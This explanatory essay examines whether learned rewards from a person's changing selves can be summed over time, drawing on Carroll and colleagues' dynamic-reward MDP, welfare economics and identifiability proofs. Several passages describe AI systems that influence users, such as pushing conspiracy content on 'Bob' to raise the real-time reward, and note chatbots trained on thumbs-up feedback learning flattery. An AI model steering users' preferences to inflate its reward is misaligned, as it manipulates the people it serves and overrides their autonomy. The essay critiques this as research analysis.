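# How accurate learned reward functions must be before rewards at different times can be compared

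## The argument about adding up rewards judged at different times

A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for actions someone judges better. Instead of listing correct behaviours, designers of AI systems write down or estimate these numbers, then train the system to collect as much reward as it can. Estimating the numbers from what a person does or says is called reward learning. People change, so a reward function learned from someone this year may differ from one learned next year. A system that deals with the same person for a long time will encounter both, and the usual training objective adds the rewards together. Whether that sum is meaningful depends partly on how accurate the learned numbers are. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) noted this dependence in an appendix to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*,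 but did not say how much accuracy would be enough.

### Reward functions and where they come from

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, which returns a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule by which the system chooses its actions. The horizon $H$ is the number of timesteps over which rewards count. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total,

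$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

The best choice depends a good deal on the horizon. A music player with a horizon of one song picks the song most likely to please the listener now. With a horizon of a hundred songs, it may do better to play something unfamiliar first, if that makes the listener enjoy the later ones more.

A person's reward function can't be observed directly, so learning methods infer it from three main sources of feedback. The most common in current work with language models is pairwise choices. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert asks which of two chatbots wrote the better short poem about an optimistic goldfish. This question has no factual answer, unlike "who is the president?", but people can still choose a poem, and a learning method can fit rewards to their choices. It usually does so with the Bradley-Terry model, in which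 the probability of choosing A over B is $1/(1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))})$, so a larger difference in reward makes the choice more predictable.

Demonstrations are another source. A commuter who takes the slow river road every morning gives some evidence that she values the river more than the ten minutes she loses. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function from behaviour like hers. Ratings are the most direct of the three, and an everyday example is the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on chatbot training, Carroll (2024) describes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that encouraged a model to get thumbs-up from its users.

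*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that inverse reinforcement learning and the main ways of training language models on human preferences all assume that a reward or utility function models those preferences well. Lambert adds that in reinforcement learning a given state and action should return a fixed number, whereas human preferences drift with experience. Preferences can also shift over short periods. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that hunger and arousal alter people's impatience and their judgement of risk, and that people who plan to wait for a larger reward often switch to the smaller one as the moment of choice approaches. They also cite the classic finding that a medical treatment looks better when it is described by survival rates rather than death rates, even though the probabilities are identical. This last effect may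 well not be a change in what anyone wants, but a learning method has only people's answers to learn from, and those change with the description.

### A decision process in which the evaluator changes

Carroll and colleagues study this by extending the Markov decision process to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), defined as a tuple $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}\rangle$. The extension adds $\theta$, the person's cognitive state, which includes everything about them that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ in the set $\Theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$. The transition function becomes $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, so the system's action can change the person as well as the outside world.

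Each $R_\theta$ covers every event, including events that happen while the person is in some other cognitive state. So we can ask how a man values, today, what a system will do to him next year, when he has come to think differently. The paper gives this as its reason for not folding $\theta$ into the ordinary state and writing down one large reward function. Doing that either commits the designer to judging each step by the person's state at that step or leaves open whose judgement should apply, and it doesn't settle in either case whether the choice was a good one.

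Judging each step by the person as they are at that step gives the real-time reward objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1}\right], \quad \text{where } r_t = R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

This is the usual sum of rewards, except that the reward function now has the subscript $\theta_t$. The idea is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. The initial-reward objective instead uses $R_{\theta_0}$ throughout, so that the person at the start judges everything, and the final-reward objective uses the reward function of the person at the end. The paper compares eight such objectives in all and finds fault with each.

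For the question of accuracy the important difference is where the numbers in a sum come from. Under initial reward they all come from one person in one state, and no exchange rate between selves enters. Real-time reward adds numbers from different selves within a single run of the system. (Final reward is an in-between case: one self supplies all the numbers in a run, but two policies may leave the person in different states, and ranking them means comparing those states.)

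### Bob

The paper's main example involves a man called Bob and a system that can show him conspiracy theories. Bob's cognitive state is either natural or influenced, and it starts as natural. At each timestep, the system either shows him the content, which puts or keeps him in the influenced state, or does nothing, which returns him to the natural state. In the natural state, Bob assigns a reward of 10 to inaction and -100 to being shown the content. In the influenced state, he assigns -100 to inaction and 100 to the content.

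Suppose the system shows him the content at every step. Natural Bob gives the first step a reward of -100, and influenced Bob gives each of the remaining $H-1$ steps a reward of 100. The total is $-100 + 100(H-1)$, compared with $10H$ if the system never shows him the content.

| Horizon | Constant influence | Constant inaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

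Influence gives the higher total reward from the third step on. Delaying it lowers the total, because each step of waiting adds 10 and gives up 100. So for any horizon longer than two steps, the policy that maximises the real-time sum starts influencing immediately and never stops.

Natural Bob and influenced Bob would each judge the whole run differently. Natural Bob would score constant influence at $-100H$ and inaction at $10H$, because he objects to the content even for a future in which he has come to like it. Influenced Bob would score influence at $100H$ and inaction at $-100H$. No policy is best for both, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. The real-time sum resolves it by using natural Bob's reward for one step and influenced Bob's for all the others, and the system's own action determines which steps each Bob judges.

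The pattern is fairly general. The authors prove a theorem for cases with two cognitive states and deterministic transitions, in which the system can move the person from one state to the other but never back. If the long-run average of real-time reward after the change exceeds the best average attainable without it, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the change. Bob's case does not strictly fit the theorem, since inaction restores him, but the arithmetic is the same. The one-off loss of reward from influencing him, however strongly the original self feels it, becomes negligible on average as the horizon grows, so the outcome depends on comparing the levels of reward reported by the two selves.

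The paper gives a second story with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she values at -100 while tired and at 100 once energised. She values being left alone at 10 when tired and -100 when energised. Many readers who want Bob left in peace will think that Diana should get her nudge. The two cases have the same mathematical structure, so no formula that takes only that structure as input can give the favoured answer in both. Intuitions about Bob are therefore not enough to rule out the real-time objective.

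### The critic's reply and the three conditions

Carroll and colleagues consider a blunt defence of influencing Bob. A critic argues that if the reward values in the example are correct, influencing Bob must be optimal, because he loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step. The critic attributes any discomfort with this result to squeamishness about conspiracy theories.

The authors answer that the critic's argument needs three further assumptions. Rewards must be additive over time, so that the worth of a stretch of life is the sum of the worth of its moments. The selves must be comparable, meaning that a unit of reward reported by natural Bob is worth the same as a unit reported by influenced Bob. And the methods that produced the numbers must be "sufficiently correct" to give confidence that comparing rewards across timesteps makes sense.

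They do not contest additivity. All their own objectives use sums of rewards, and they say that they implicitly endorse the assumption, though they note that philosophers dispute it as an account of well-being. They add in a footnote that the assumption can be made trivial. If the state includes the whole history and reward comes only at the end, any overall judgement of a run is a "sum" with a single term. This is true but helps the critic little, because a single verdict at the end is not a total of the judgements Bob made at each step, which the real-time objective was meant to respect.

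The authors try to remain agnostic about whether rewards judged at different times are comparable. Another of their examples shows how much depends on that assumption. The natural and influenced selves both prefer inaction at every step, but the influenced self gives higher numbers to both options, 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. The real-time sum then favours influence at every step except the last, because influence keeps the person in the state with the higher numbers. Neither self wants this. The case for influence depends entirely on treating the influenced self's 20 as more than the natural self's figure for inaction. The authors raise the possibility that the person really is better off in the high-reward state, but they side with the person's autonomy. A defender of influence could insist on that possibility only if the two selves' rewards are comparable.

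The paper is agnostic about whether rewards at different times can be compared, but it takes a position on accuracy. According to the paper, even someone who welcomes such comparisons still needs reward learning to be good enough, and it expresses doubt that it is. Correct estimates are hard to get in practice, and each self might exaggerate its numbers to outvote the other. The paper sets no threshold and proposes no test. A workable reading of "sufficiently correct" is that ranking policies by the estimated sum of rewards gives the same order as ranking them by the true sum. On this reading, an estimate can get every number wrong and still pass if the order is the same. It can also get each self's preferences exactly right and fail, because adding a constant to one self's numbers doesn't affect that self's choices but can change which policy has the larger total.

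A learned reward function can be accurate in this sense only if rewards at different times are comparable. If no fact relates natural Bob's reward units to influenced Bob's, there is no true sum across times for an estimate to match, and better data cannot supply one. Even if such a fact exists, the available methods might miss it.

The authors claim that nobody could conclusively establish the real-time objective as the correct one except by assuming it, and they doubt that it would be better than its rivals even if every difficulty were resolved. This does not prove that influencing Bob is wrong, nor do they claim that it does. The critic can reply that Bob is an invented character with stipulated numbers, so it seems odd to answer "if the numbers are correct" by worrying about measurement error.

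### Rewards as the output of a learning method

The rejoinder fails because of how Carroll and colleagues define a reward function. They define $R_\theta$ as the output of a state-of-the-art reward learning technique applied to a person in cognitive state $\theta$, to learn how that person would currently evaluate any transition. Bob's -100 therefore stands in for what such a technique would plausibly return, for instance after asking him to assign values to each possible event. Carroll and colleagues say that values obtained this way are "somewhat mis-specified", because people are imperfect at giving feedback about what they want. The example stipulates only that the method returns -100, not that this value is correct.

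The paper is concerned with familiar kinds of error. A method may infer from clicks that people prefer clickbait, or from a weak chess player's moves that he is trying to lose. Someone who eats a donut she had resolved to refuse will appear to have wanted it, and users who choose flattering replies from a chatbot will appear to want flattery. Most methods assume Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options exponentially more often and with a fixed amount of noise, and they usually assume full information as well. When people depart from these assumptions, the learned reward is distorted. Hunger can also affect it. A person who has just eaten breakfast does not want another, and a method that ignores satiation will record a change of reward function. The paper describes it as debatable whether this should count as a change, but a sum across timesteps includes it along with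 the errors above.

The authors don't define $R_\theta$ as what the person truly wants because, they argue, nobody has access to that. One way to get access would be to infer the true function from biased and inconsistent feedback, which requires a correct model of how people go wrong. The other would be to put the person in a condition where their feedback is free of bias. Philosophers call someone in such a condition an ideal observer, and one of them, Roderick Firth, required the observer to be omniscient. Neither approach looks feasible, and the authors conclude that learned reward functions, with their apparent changes over time, are probably the best that anyone will have.

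There is a wrinkle in this. If $R_\theta$ is by definition whatever the best method returns, then it cannot be mistaken about itself, and "sufficiently correct" has nothing to be correct about. The accuracy condition only makes sense against some further target. The authors do allow for one: they treat a true reward function as a useful abstraction, and they mention the possibility of a separate true function for each cognitive state. It helps to keep the two apart in the notation, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) does in a setting with fixed preferences, where $r$ is the ground-truth reward function and $\hat r$ a learned approximation. In the same way, let $R_\theta$ from here on stand for how the person in state $\theta$ really evaluates things, and $\hat R_\theta$ for what a method learns. A system in practice then maximises

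$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \hat R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

and the critic's claim comes apart into two. If 10, -100 and 100 are values of $R$ on a common scale, and rewards add up, then influencing Bob does maximise his total reward and the critic has won that much. If they are values of $\hat R$, the conclusion needs the extra premise that the estimates preserve the order of the totals. Only the second claim bears on a system that somebody could build.

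The distinction also limits what Bob's example can show. Under the paper's interpretation, the example is evidence against maximising a sum of learned rewards, but it leaves open whether maximising a sum of true and comparable rewards would be equally suspect. The argument against that second kind of sum has to rely on the case in which both selves prefer inaction.

### Systems that resemble the real-time sum

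Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest. Their reward at each step is usually engagement, such as a click, and the user clicks in whatever cognitive state they are in at the time, so adding up predicted clicks over a long session implicitly adds up $\hat R_{\theta_t}$. TAMER, a method in which a human trainer gives feedback in real time while the system acts, has the same structure, though the trainer may be judging the results from outside rather than living with them. A chatbot would also have this structure if its developers collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply, or made the user pick one of two replies in order to continue, and then trained it to maximise the total over whole conversations. As of 2024, Carroll and colleagues did not know this to be common practice.

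Many other methods do not fit this pattern. In standard training of language models on human preferences, annotators compare finished replies. This is closer to final reward if each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as a timestep, and closer to a horizon of one if each reply does. Learning from demonstrations is closer to initial reward, provided that giving the demonstration does not change the person. Most deployed recommenders, according to the same paper, looked only one step ahead. But such a system can, under mild assumptions, converge on the same policy as one that plans ahead if it picks each video by its predicted effect on the length of the whole session and its operators keep retraining it on the results.

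All these matches are approximate and hold under the authors' idealised conditions. The information available to the system must reveal the user's cognitive state, people in the same state must change in the same way, and training must cover the range of people and situations the system will meet. Where these conditions fail, the learned reward will probably blend different people and different moods in proportions that nobody chose. The coverage condition also requires the learned reward function to be a "sufficiently good approximation" over that range, so accuracy matters even in deciding which objective a real system is pursuing.

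## Philosophical and economic arguments on comparing one person's evaluations across time

Economists have long argued over whether one person's gain can be weighed against another's loss. Whether the rewards of Bob's two selves have a true sum is a similar question. Natural Bob and influenced Bob share a body, but comparing their rewards raises the same difficulty.

### Units and zero points

If Bob prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, we can record his preferences as 3, 2 and 1 or equally well as 900, 2 and 1. Economists call an evaluation ordinal if it records only the order of his preferences. Adding such numbers is pointless because the totals depend on which numbers we happened to choose. A cardinal evaluation also records how large the differences are. One standard way to obtain it is to use gambles. If Bob is indifferent between coffee for certain and a coin toss between tea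 and water, the value of coffee is halfway between the values of the other two.

Cardinal evaluations still have an arbitrary unit and zero point, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the size of a degree and in where they put zero. If $R_\theta$ describes someone's cardinal evaluations in cognitive state $\theta$, so does $\alpha_\theta R_\theta + \beta_\theta$ for any positive scale $\alpha_\theta$ and any offset $\beta_\theta$. Two selves share a unit if any rescaling must use the same $\alpha$ for both, and they also share a zero point if it must use the same $\beta$ as well.

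In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) wrote that the literature on comparing people's welfare had considered only two views: that welfare is fully comparable, as Alfred Marshall assumed, or that it is not comparable at all, as Lionel Robbins held. Sen observed that many everyday judgements need some comparability but not full comparability, and he developed a continuum of assumptions between the two views.

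How much comparability a sum needs depends on whether the policy can change who does the judging. Take a woman who is brisk in the mornings and gloomy in the evenings, whatever her planning assistant does. Over thirty days each self judges thirty steps. If the evening self's numbers are all 50 too high, every plan gains 1,500 and the best plan is still the best. If they are all twice too large, her evenings count double and the best plan may change. So the assistant needs a common unit for the two selves but can do without a common zero. In general, when selves share a unit but have their own offsets, the real-time sum becomes

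$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \left(\alpha R_{\theta_t} + \beta_{\theta_t}\right)\right] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}\right] + \sum_\theta \beta_\theta N_\theta(\pi),$$

where $N_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected number of steps that the person spends in state $\theta$ under policy $\pi$. The last term is a constant as long as no policy affects how long each self is in charge.

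Bob's system does affect how he changes. Subtracting 90 from both of influenced Bob's numbers gives 10 for the content and -190 for inaction. He still prefers the content by 200, but constant influence now totals $10H - 110$ against $10H$ for inaction, so the real-time sum favours inaction at every horizon. One of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare avoids this by allowing only policies under which the person changes as they would have without the system. A shared unit is enough for that objective, but in most of their examples the only policy it permits is doing nothing.

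A shared zero solves the problem when the horizon $H$ is fixed, because a common offset $\beta$ adds the same $\beta H$ to every policy's total reward. If the system can also shorten or prolong the interaction, the zero must represent something specific, such as a moment that is neither good nor bad.

Partial comparability can be enough for some verdicts. Suppose that the two Bobs share a zero, and that one unit of influenced Bob's reward is worth $k$ units of natural Bob's. Constant influence then beats inaction when

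$$k > \frac{H+10}{10(H-1)}.$$

Suppose also that we are confident only that $k$ is between a half and two. At a horizon of three the threshold is 0.65, which is inside this range, so we can't tell whether influencing Bob is better. From a horizon of four onwards the threshold is below a half, so influencing him is better for every $k$ in the range. The critic who defended influencing Bob therefore needs some grounds for a range of exchange rates and for the shared zero, but he doesn't need an exact rate.

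### Adding up moments of experience

*Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) makes the most careful case for comparing a person's experiences at different moments. It distinguishes decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome feels. In its example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which shocks him whenever he uses it. He never remembers the shocks, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and a method that learned his rewards from his choices would miss the pain.

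Their basic quantity is instant utility, the pleasure or distress of a single moment as the person reports it at the time. They argue that it has a natural zero. Someone who puts one hand in each of two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other, will eventually report that neither hand feels hot or cold. Different stimuli can produce this neutral experience, but they think the experience itself is constant, so it can help to match one person's feelings at different times. They think it even supports some comparisons between people.

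They then lay down three axioms for the total utility of a stretch of experience. Adding a neutral stretch leaves the total unchanged. Raising instant utility at some moment never lowers the total. And replacing one part with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it. They prove that these axioms hold exactly when total utility ranks stretches of experience by

$$\int v(u(t))\,dt,$$

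where $u(t)$ is instant utility and $v$ is a nondecreasing function with $v(0)=0$. This is a striking result, because it needs only ordinal measurements of each moment plus a known zero. The unit comes from trade-offs between intensity and duration. If an hour at one level is worth as much as two hours at another, $v$ must be twice as high at the first level. With a further axiom, which makes differences in instant utility meaningful, $v$ drops out and the total is simply the integral of $u$.

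The proof assumes that the scale of instant utility is calibrated the same way in all the situations being compared. Kahneman and colleagues concede that this assumption is likely to fail when the situations are radically different, such as when a person is a baby and when they are an adult. The difference between Bob before and after his conversion is presumably smaller than that, but larger than between situations where the calibration clearly stays the same.

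Some evidence suggests that people use similar scales. In one study, 53 colonoscopy patients gave no ratings during the procedure, while an observer estimated their discomfort every minute. The average of the observer's peak and final estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations, which would be hard to explain if every patient rated pain on a private scale. This is weaker evidence about people whose values change over time, because the correlation would be the same if all the patients used larger units than the observer, and a colonoscopy does not usually change anyone's values.

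A more serious limitation is that the theory covers only feelings. Kahneman and colleagues say that it applies where a separate value judgement makes experience the relevant criterion. Natural Bob gives -100 to a future in which he enjoys the content because he objects to that future, not because it would feel bad, so the integral would leave his objection out.

People do not always choose by such totals even when only feelings are at stake. In another experiment, 32 volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. On a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter trial and more. Kahneman and colleagues treat this as a mistake caused by memory, which gives most weight to the worst moment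 and the end and largely ignores duration. The choice is a mistake only if the standard is the sum of moments. Someone who takes a person's own considered evaluation as the standard could say that the volunteers preferred a better ending.

### Whether moments add up at all

The third axiom rules out any interaction between one stretch of time and the next. Kahneman and colleagues admit that this is unreasonable for activities, since the appeal of a strenuous afternoon walk depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. They answer that instant utility already reflects the morning's effects. If you are tired, you enjoy the walk less, and the integral includes that lower instant utility.

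In a 2024 reply, Read gives two further conditions. First, the measure must capture everything the person feels. A party guest who is asked how happy she is may report only the happiness that the party gives her, and a patient rating pain may also be feeling fear, hope or curiosity. Second, the episode must contribute the same amount to any life it appears in. Read could not think of an episode that did, and suggests that in practice we may have to combine all the episodes of a single life. For a system that adds up rewards, this seems to be an objection to short horizons more than to sums, because a longer sum would include the episode's later effects.

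Lengthening the sum does not help with Read's other example, the van Gogh of legend, who struggled all his life to master his craft and got no reward for it. His feelings from moment to moment may have added up to less than those of an unremarkable, contented man, yet he might have preferred his own life. A defender of sums can say that van Gogh valued something other than his own welfare. Or she can count the achievement as a reward, but then she is adding up values as well as feelings, and the neutral point between pleasure and pain can no longer serve as the zero.

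### Treating a person as a group

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, offers a way to add up values directly. His own problem was whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might endorse the adoption. He proposes that in such cases Pettigrew should regard himself as a corporate entity made up of selves with different values. The right choice maximises a weighted average of their utilities,

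$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i u_i(x),$$

where $x$ is an outcome and $w_i$ is the weight of self $i$. He calls this the Aggregate Utility Solution.

It differs from the real-time sum because each self judges the whole outcome, including the parts that other selves live through. If influenced Bob has a weight of $w$ and natural Bob has $1-w$, then with the original numbers, constant influence beats inaction when $w$ is greater than $11/31$, or about 0.35. The horizon cancels out, so the system cannot strengthen the case for influence just by keeping Bob influenced for longer.

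The result still depends on comparability. Doubling a self's weight has the same effect as doubling its unit, so "equal weight for every self" has no definite meaning until the units are fixed. And if only the selves who come to exist count, influenced Bob's evaluation of a future in which the system leaves him alone doesn't count. Changing his zero point can then change the verdict again. A defender might look for a preference that Bob's conversion left unchanged, perhaps for relief from a toothache over the toothache itself, and treat the difference between the two outcomes as equally large for both selves. That would fix the unit, but it assumes that the strength of the preference also stayed the same.

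In a later paper on nudges, Pettigrew takes up a problem that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had raised for judging nudges by whether people approve of them afterwards. Some nudges lead to experiences that change a person's values, and the person then approves only because of the change. Influenced Bob's enthusiasm is of this kind, so it may be sincere and as strong as he reports but still be a poor reason to have influenced him. Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, likewise ask which of a person's selves has normative authority, a question that putting the selves' evaluations on a scale with a common unit and zero would not answer.

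### Strotz, Schelling and Parfit

Carroll and colleagues cite three writers who argue against comparisons across time. Robert Strotz (1955) studied a person who plans his spending over several years and gives less weight to later years. Unless the weights decline at a constant rate, he will want to abandon the plan when the later years come, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz concluded that such a person is in effect many individuals, and that comparing utility within a single life therefore raises the same problem as comparing it between people.

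Thomas Schelling (1984) described people who struggle against themselves, like the smoker who destroys his cigarettes in disgust and a few hours later goes looking for an open shop. Each self behaves sensibly given its own aims and tries to thwart the other. Nothing about his resolve or his craving determines how to weigh one against the other, so an outsider who wants to help has to decide which self to help.

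In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that we are connected to our later selves largely by memory, intention and character, and that these connections hold to different degrees and can weaken over decades. If so, the fact that influenced Bob is still Bob is a poor reason to assume that his numbers mean the same as they did before. Carroll and colleagues adapt one of Parfit's cases, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, after which he would dislike the life and give it -10 at every step. Adding the value of fulfilling his ambition to the misery it brings him seems to require a common measure for quite different things.

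These arguments don't prove that comparison across time is impossible. Strotz and Parfit make comparing one person's evaluations at different times seem more like comparing two people's, but Kahneman and colleagues think that comparisons between people are often feasible as well. Comparisons within one person also have the advantage that she can remember her earlier experiences. For example, most of us would say with some confidence that last year's broken leg hurt more than this morning's headache.

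The sceptic can answer that a memory is the present self's report about a past one, on the present self's scale. Memory can also be badly wrong about totals. In a study of colonoscopies that lasted 23 minutes on average and varied widely in length, the correlation between duration and patients' overall evaluations was only 0.03. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average. This is reasonable for pain over an hour or so, but it would do little for Bob, whose new opinions affect how he remembers his old objection. A shared scale is therefore most credible for one adult's feelings over a short period, and least credible for judgements made before and after a change of values, where the real-time sum most depends on it.

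### Setting the scale by rule

If no fact determines the scale, a designer can choose one. An equal-range rule rescales each self's values so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. An equal-variance rule subtracts each self's average value and divides by that self's standard deviation, so that every self's values have the same spread. Both rules look fair, but they can give different results. Suppose a woman must choose where to live, and her younger and older selves value the options as follows.

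| Option | Younger self | Older self |
|---|---|---|
| City | 10 | 0 |
| Coast | 1 | 10 |
| Village | 0 | 10 |
| Suburb | 0 | 0 |

Adding the rescaled numbers gives these totals.

| Option | Equal range | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| City | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Coast | 1.10 | 0.58 |
| Village | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Suburb | 0.00 | -1.65 |

She should move to the coast under the equal-range rule, but to the city if each self's numbers are divided by their standard deviation. The younger self cares about almost nothing except the city, so her numbers have a smaller standard deviation, and dividing by it magnifies her preference. The result also depends on which options are included. If a derelict mine is added, to which the younger self gives 0 and the older self -90, nobody would choose it, but it stretches the older self's range tenfold and shrinks her scaled preference for the coast over the city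 to 0.1. She should then move to the city under the equal-range rule too.

Both rules favour inaction at every horizon when applied to Bob's two actions. With equal ranges, natural Bob assigns 1 to inaction and influenced Bob assigns 1 to the content, so constant influence totals $H-1$ and inaction totals $H$. This reverses the critic's conclusion without any new information about Bob, because the rule assumes that different selves' favourite options are equally good. The same arithmetic favours leaving Diana on the couch, even though she would be glad of her exercise once she was energised. The rule would also treat a severely depressed man's least bad day as equal to his best day after recovery, which is hard to accept.

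### Exaggeration between selves

So far, the discussion has assumed that each self reports honestly. A reader might feel that natural Bob's -100 is too small in magnitude, and that if he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his objection should grow with the time he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues reply that this amounts to letting him choose his number to outweigh influenced Bob's.

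Suppose that natural Bob reports a cost of $C$ for being shown the content. Constant influence then totals $100(H-1) - C$, so he blocks it only if

$$C > 90H - 100.$$

At a horizon of ten, natural Bob must report more than 800. If he reports 810, influenced Bob can make influence the better option again by raising his own report from 100 to 102, which brings the total to 108, compared with 100 for inaction. Natural Bob must then go above 818, and influenced Bob can answer again. They can continue indefinitely, and after a few rounds neither number is much evidence of what either self wants.

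Limiting reports to a range from $-M$ to $M$ would stop the escalation. But if both selves exaggerate every report to the limit, inaction totals $MH$ and constant influence totals $M(H-2)$, so natural Bob wins however mild his real objection was. The limit in effect restores the equal-range rule, which discards any information about how strongly each self feels.

Research on group feedback offers a partial remedy. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies human labellers who may misreport their opinions to pull a language model towards their own views, much as users of a rating site give extreme scores to shift the average. Each labeller states a probability distribution over possible answers. Using an idea from auction theory, the method then imposes costs on the labellers so that each does best by reporting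 truthfully. Under the paper's model of the labellers' interests, the combined opinion also maximises the group's total welfare.

The two Bobs do not fit this scheme well. Park and colleagues assume a given set of labellers, whereas Bob's system influences which self gives feedback. A charge on natural Bob may also fail to deter him if influenced Bob ends up paying it. And the method maximises the sum of labellers' welfare, which assumes that their gains and losses are comparable. Even if both Bobs reported honestly, we would not know how many units of natural Bob's welfare are worth one of influenced Bob's.

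## Proofs of what feedback cannot determine

Even if natural Bob and influenced Bob share a unit and a zero point, so that their rewards have a true sum, a system would still have to work out that sum from Bob's feedback. Several proofs show that common kinds of feedback leave out some of the information it needs. More data would not help, because the proofs already assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose, neither of which real methods have.

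### Pairwise choices

Take a person in a single cognitive state who chooses between two options $n$ times, picking $w_i$ and rejecting $l_i$ on occasion $i$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of the whole record is

$$L(R,\beta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(R(w_i)-R(l_i))}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how consistent the person is. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they pick the better option almost every time. A learning method looks for the reward function $R$ that makes $L$ as large as possible. Two lines of algebra show what it can't find:

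$$\beta\,[(R(w)+c)-(R(l)+c)] = \beta\,[R(w)-R(l)]$$

$$\tfrac{\beta}{\alpha}\,[\alpha R(w)-\alpha R(l)] = \beta\,[R(w)-R(l)]$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward doesn't change any choice probability. Neither does multiplying every reward by $\alpha$ and dividing $\beta$ by $\alpha$, so strong preferences with a lot of noise look the same as weak preferences with little noise.

In the original example, natural Bob prefers inaction by 110 and influenced Bob prefers the content by 200. If $\beta$ is 0.02 for natural Bob and 0.011 for influenced Bob, each picks his preferred option 90% of the time. Inferring their rewards with the same $\beta$ for both would therefore make their preferences look equally strong, although influenced Bob's is nearly twice as strong.

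People who choose very consistently cause a different problem. If $\beta$ were 1, natural Bob would choose the content about once in $10^{48}$ choices, so any real record would show him refusing every time. The likelihood would then keep rising as the fitted gap between his two rewards grew, so no finite gap would fit best. Something other than Bob's choices, such as a penalty on large rewards, must determine the number the method returns.

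### Demonstrations and longer comparisons

People also give feedback by acting, or by comparing whole courses of action. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out which reward functions each kind of feedback cannot distinguish, and whether the differences matter for a given use. In their setting, the environment runs indefinitely and the reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

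The most important gap they find involves potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward function to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For example, a woman cycles to work either over a bridge or through a tunnel, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The bridge has a potential of 10, and every other place has a potential of 0.

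| Leg | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to bridge | 0 | 9 |
| Bridge to work | 10 | 0 |
| Home to tunnel | 4 | 4 |
| Tunnel to work | 5 | 5 |

The bridge route is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ under the original function and $9 + 0 = 9$ under the shaped one. The tunnel route is worth 8.5 under both. Shaping moves the bridge reward to an earlier leg without changing the trip's value, so we can't tell from her choice of route which function is hers.

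Shaping lowers the value of every policy by the potential of the starting state, so the order of the policies stays the same. If the environment never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every step's reward is a special case of shaping, with a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere. If episodes can end at different times, adding a constant can change the order, because a positive constant favours longer episodes and a negative one favours shorter ones.

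The table gives the main results, ignoring rewards for events that are impossible or unreachable. A trajectory is a complete run from a starting state, and a fragment is any stretch of one.

| Feedback | What unlimited data leave open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping, and how an action's expected reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
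| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Shaping that uses one potential for all starting states |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectories | The same shaping, the scale, and in some environments more |
| Preferences between gambles over trajectories | The same shaping, and the scale |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing |

The results for noisy comparisons assume that the method uses the correct $\beta$. How reward is divided among outcomes matters when an action has uncertain results. If an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, the demonstrations look the same whether the outcomes are worth 10 and 0 or 5 each.

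Noisy comparisons can reveal more than noiseless ones. Under the Boltzmann model, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the options are. Someone who never makes a mistake reveals only which option they prefer. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

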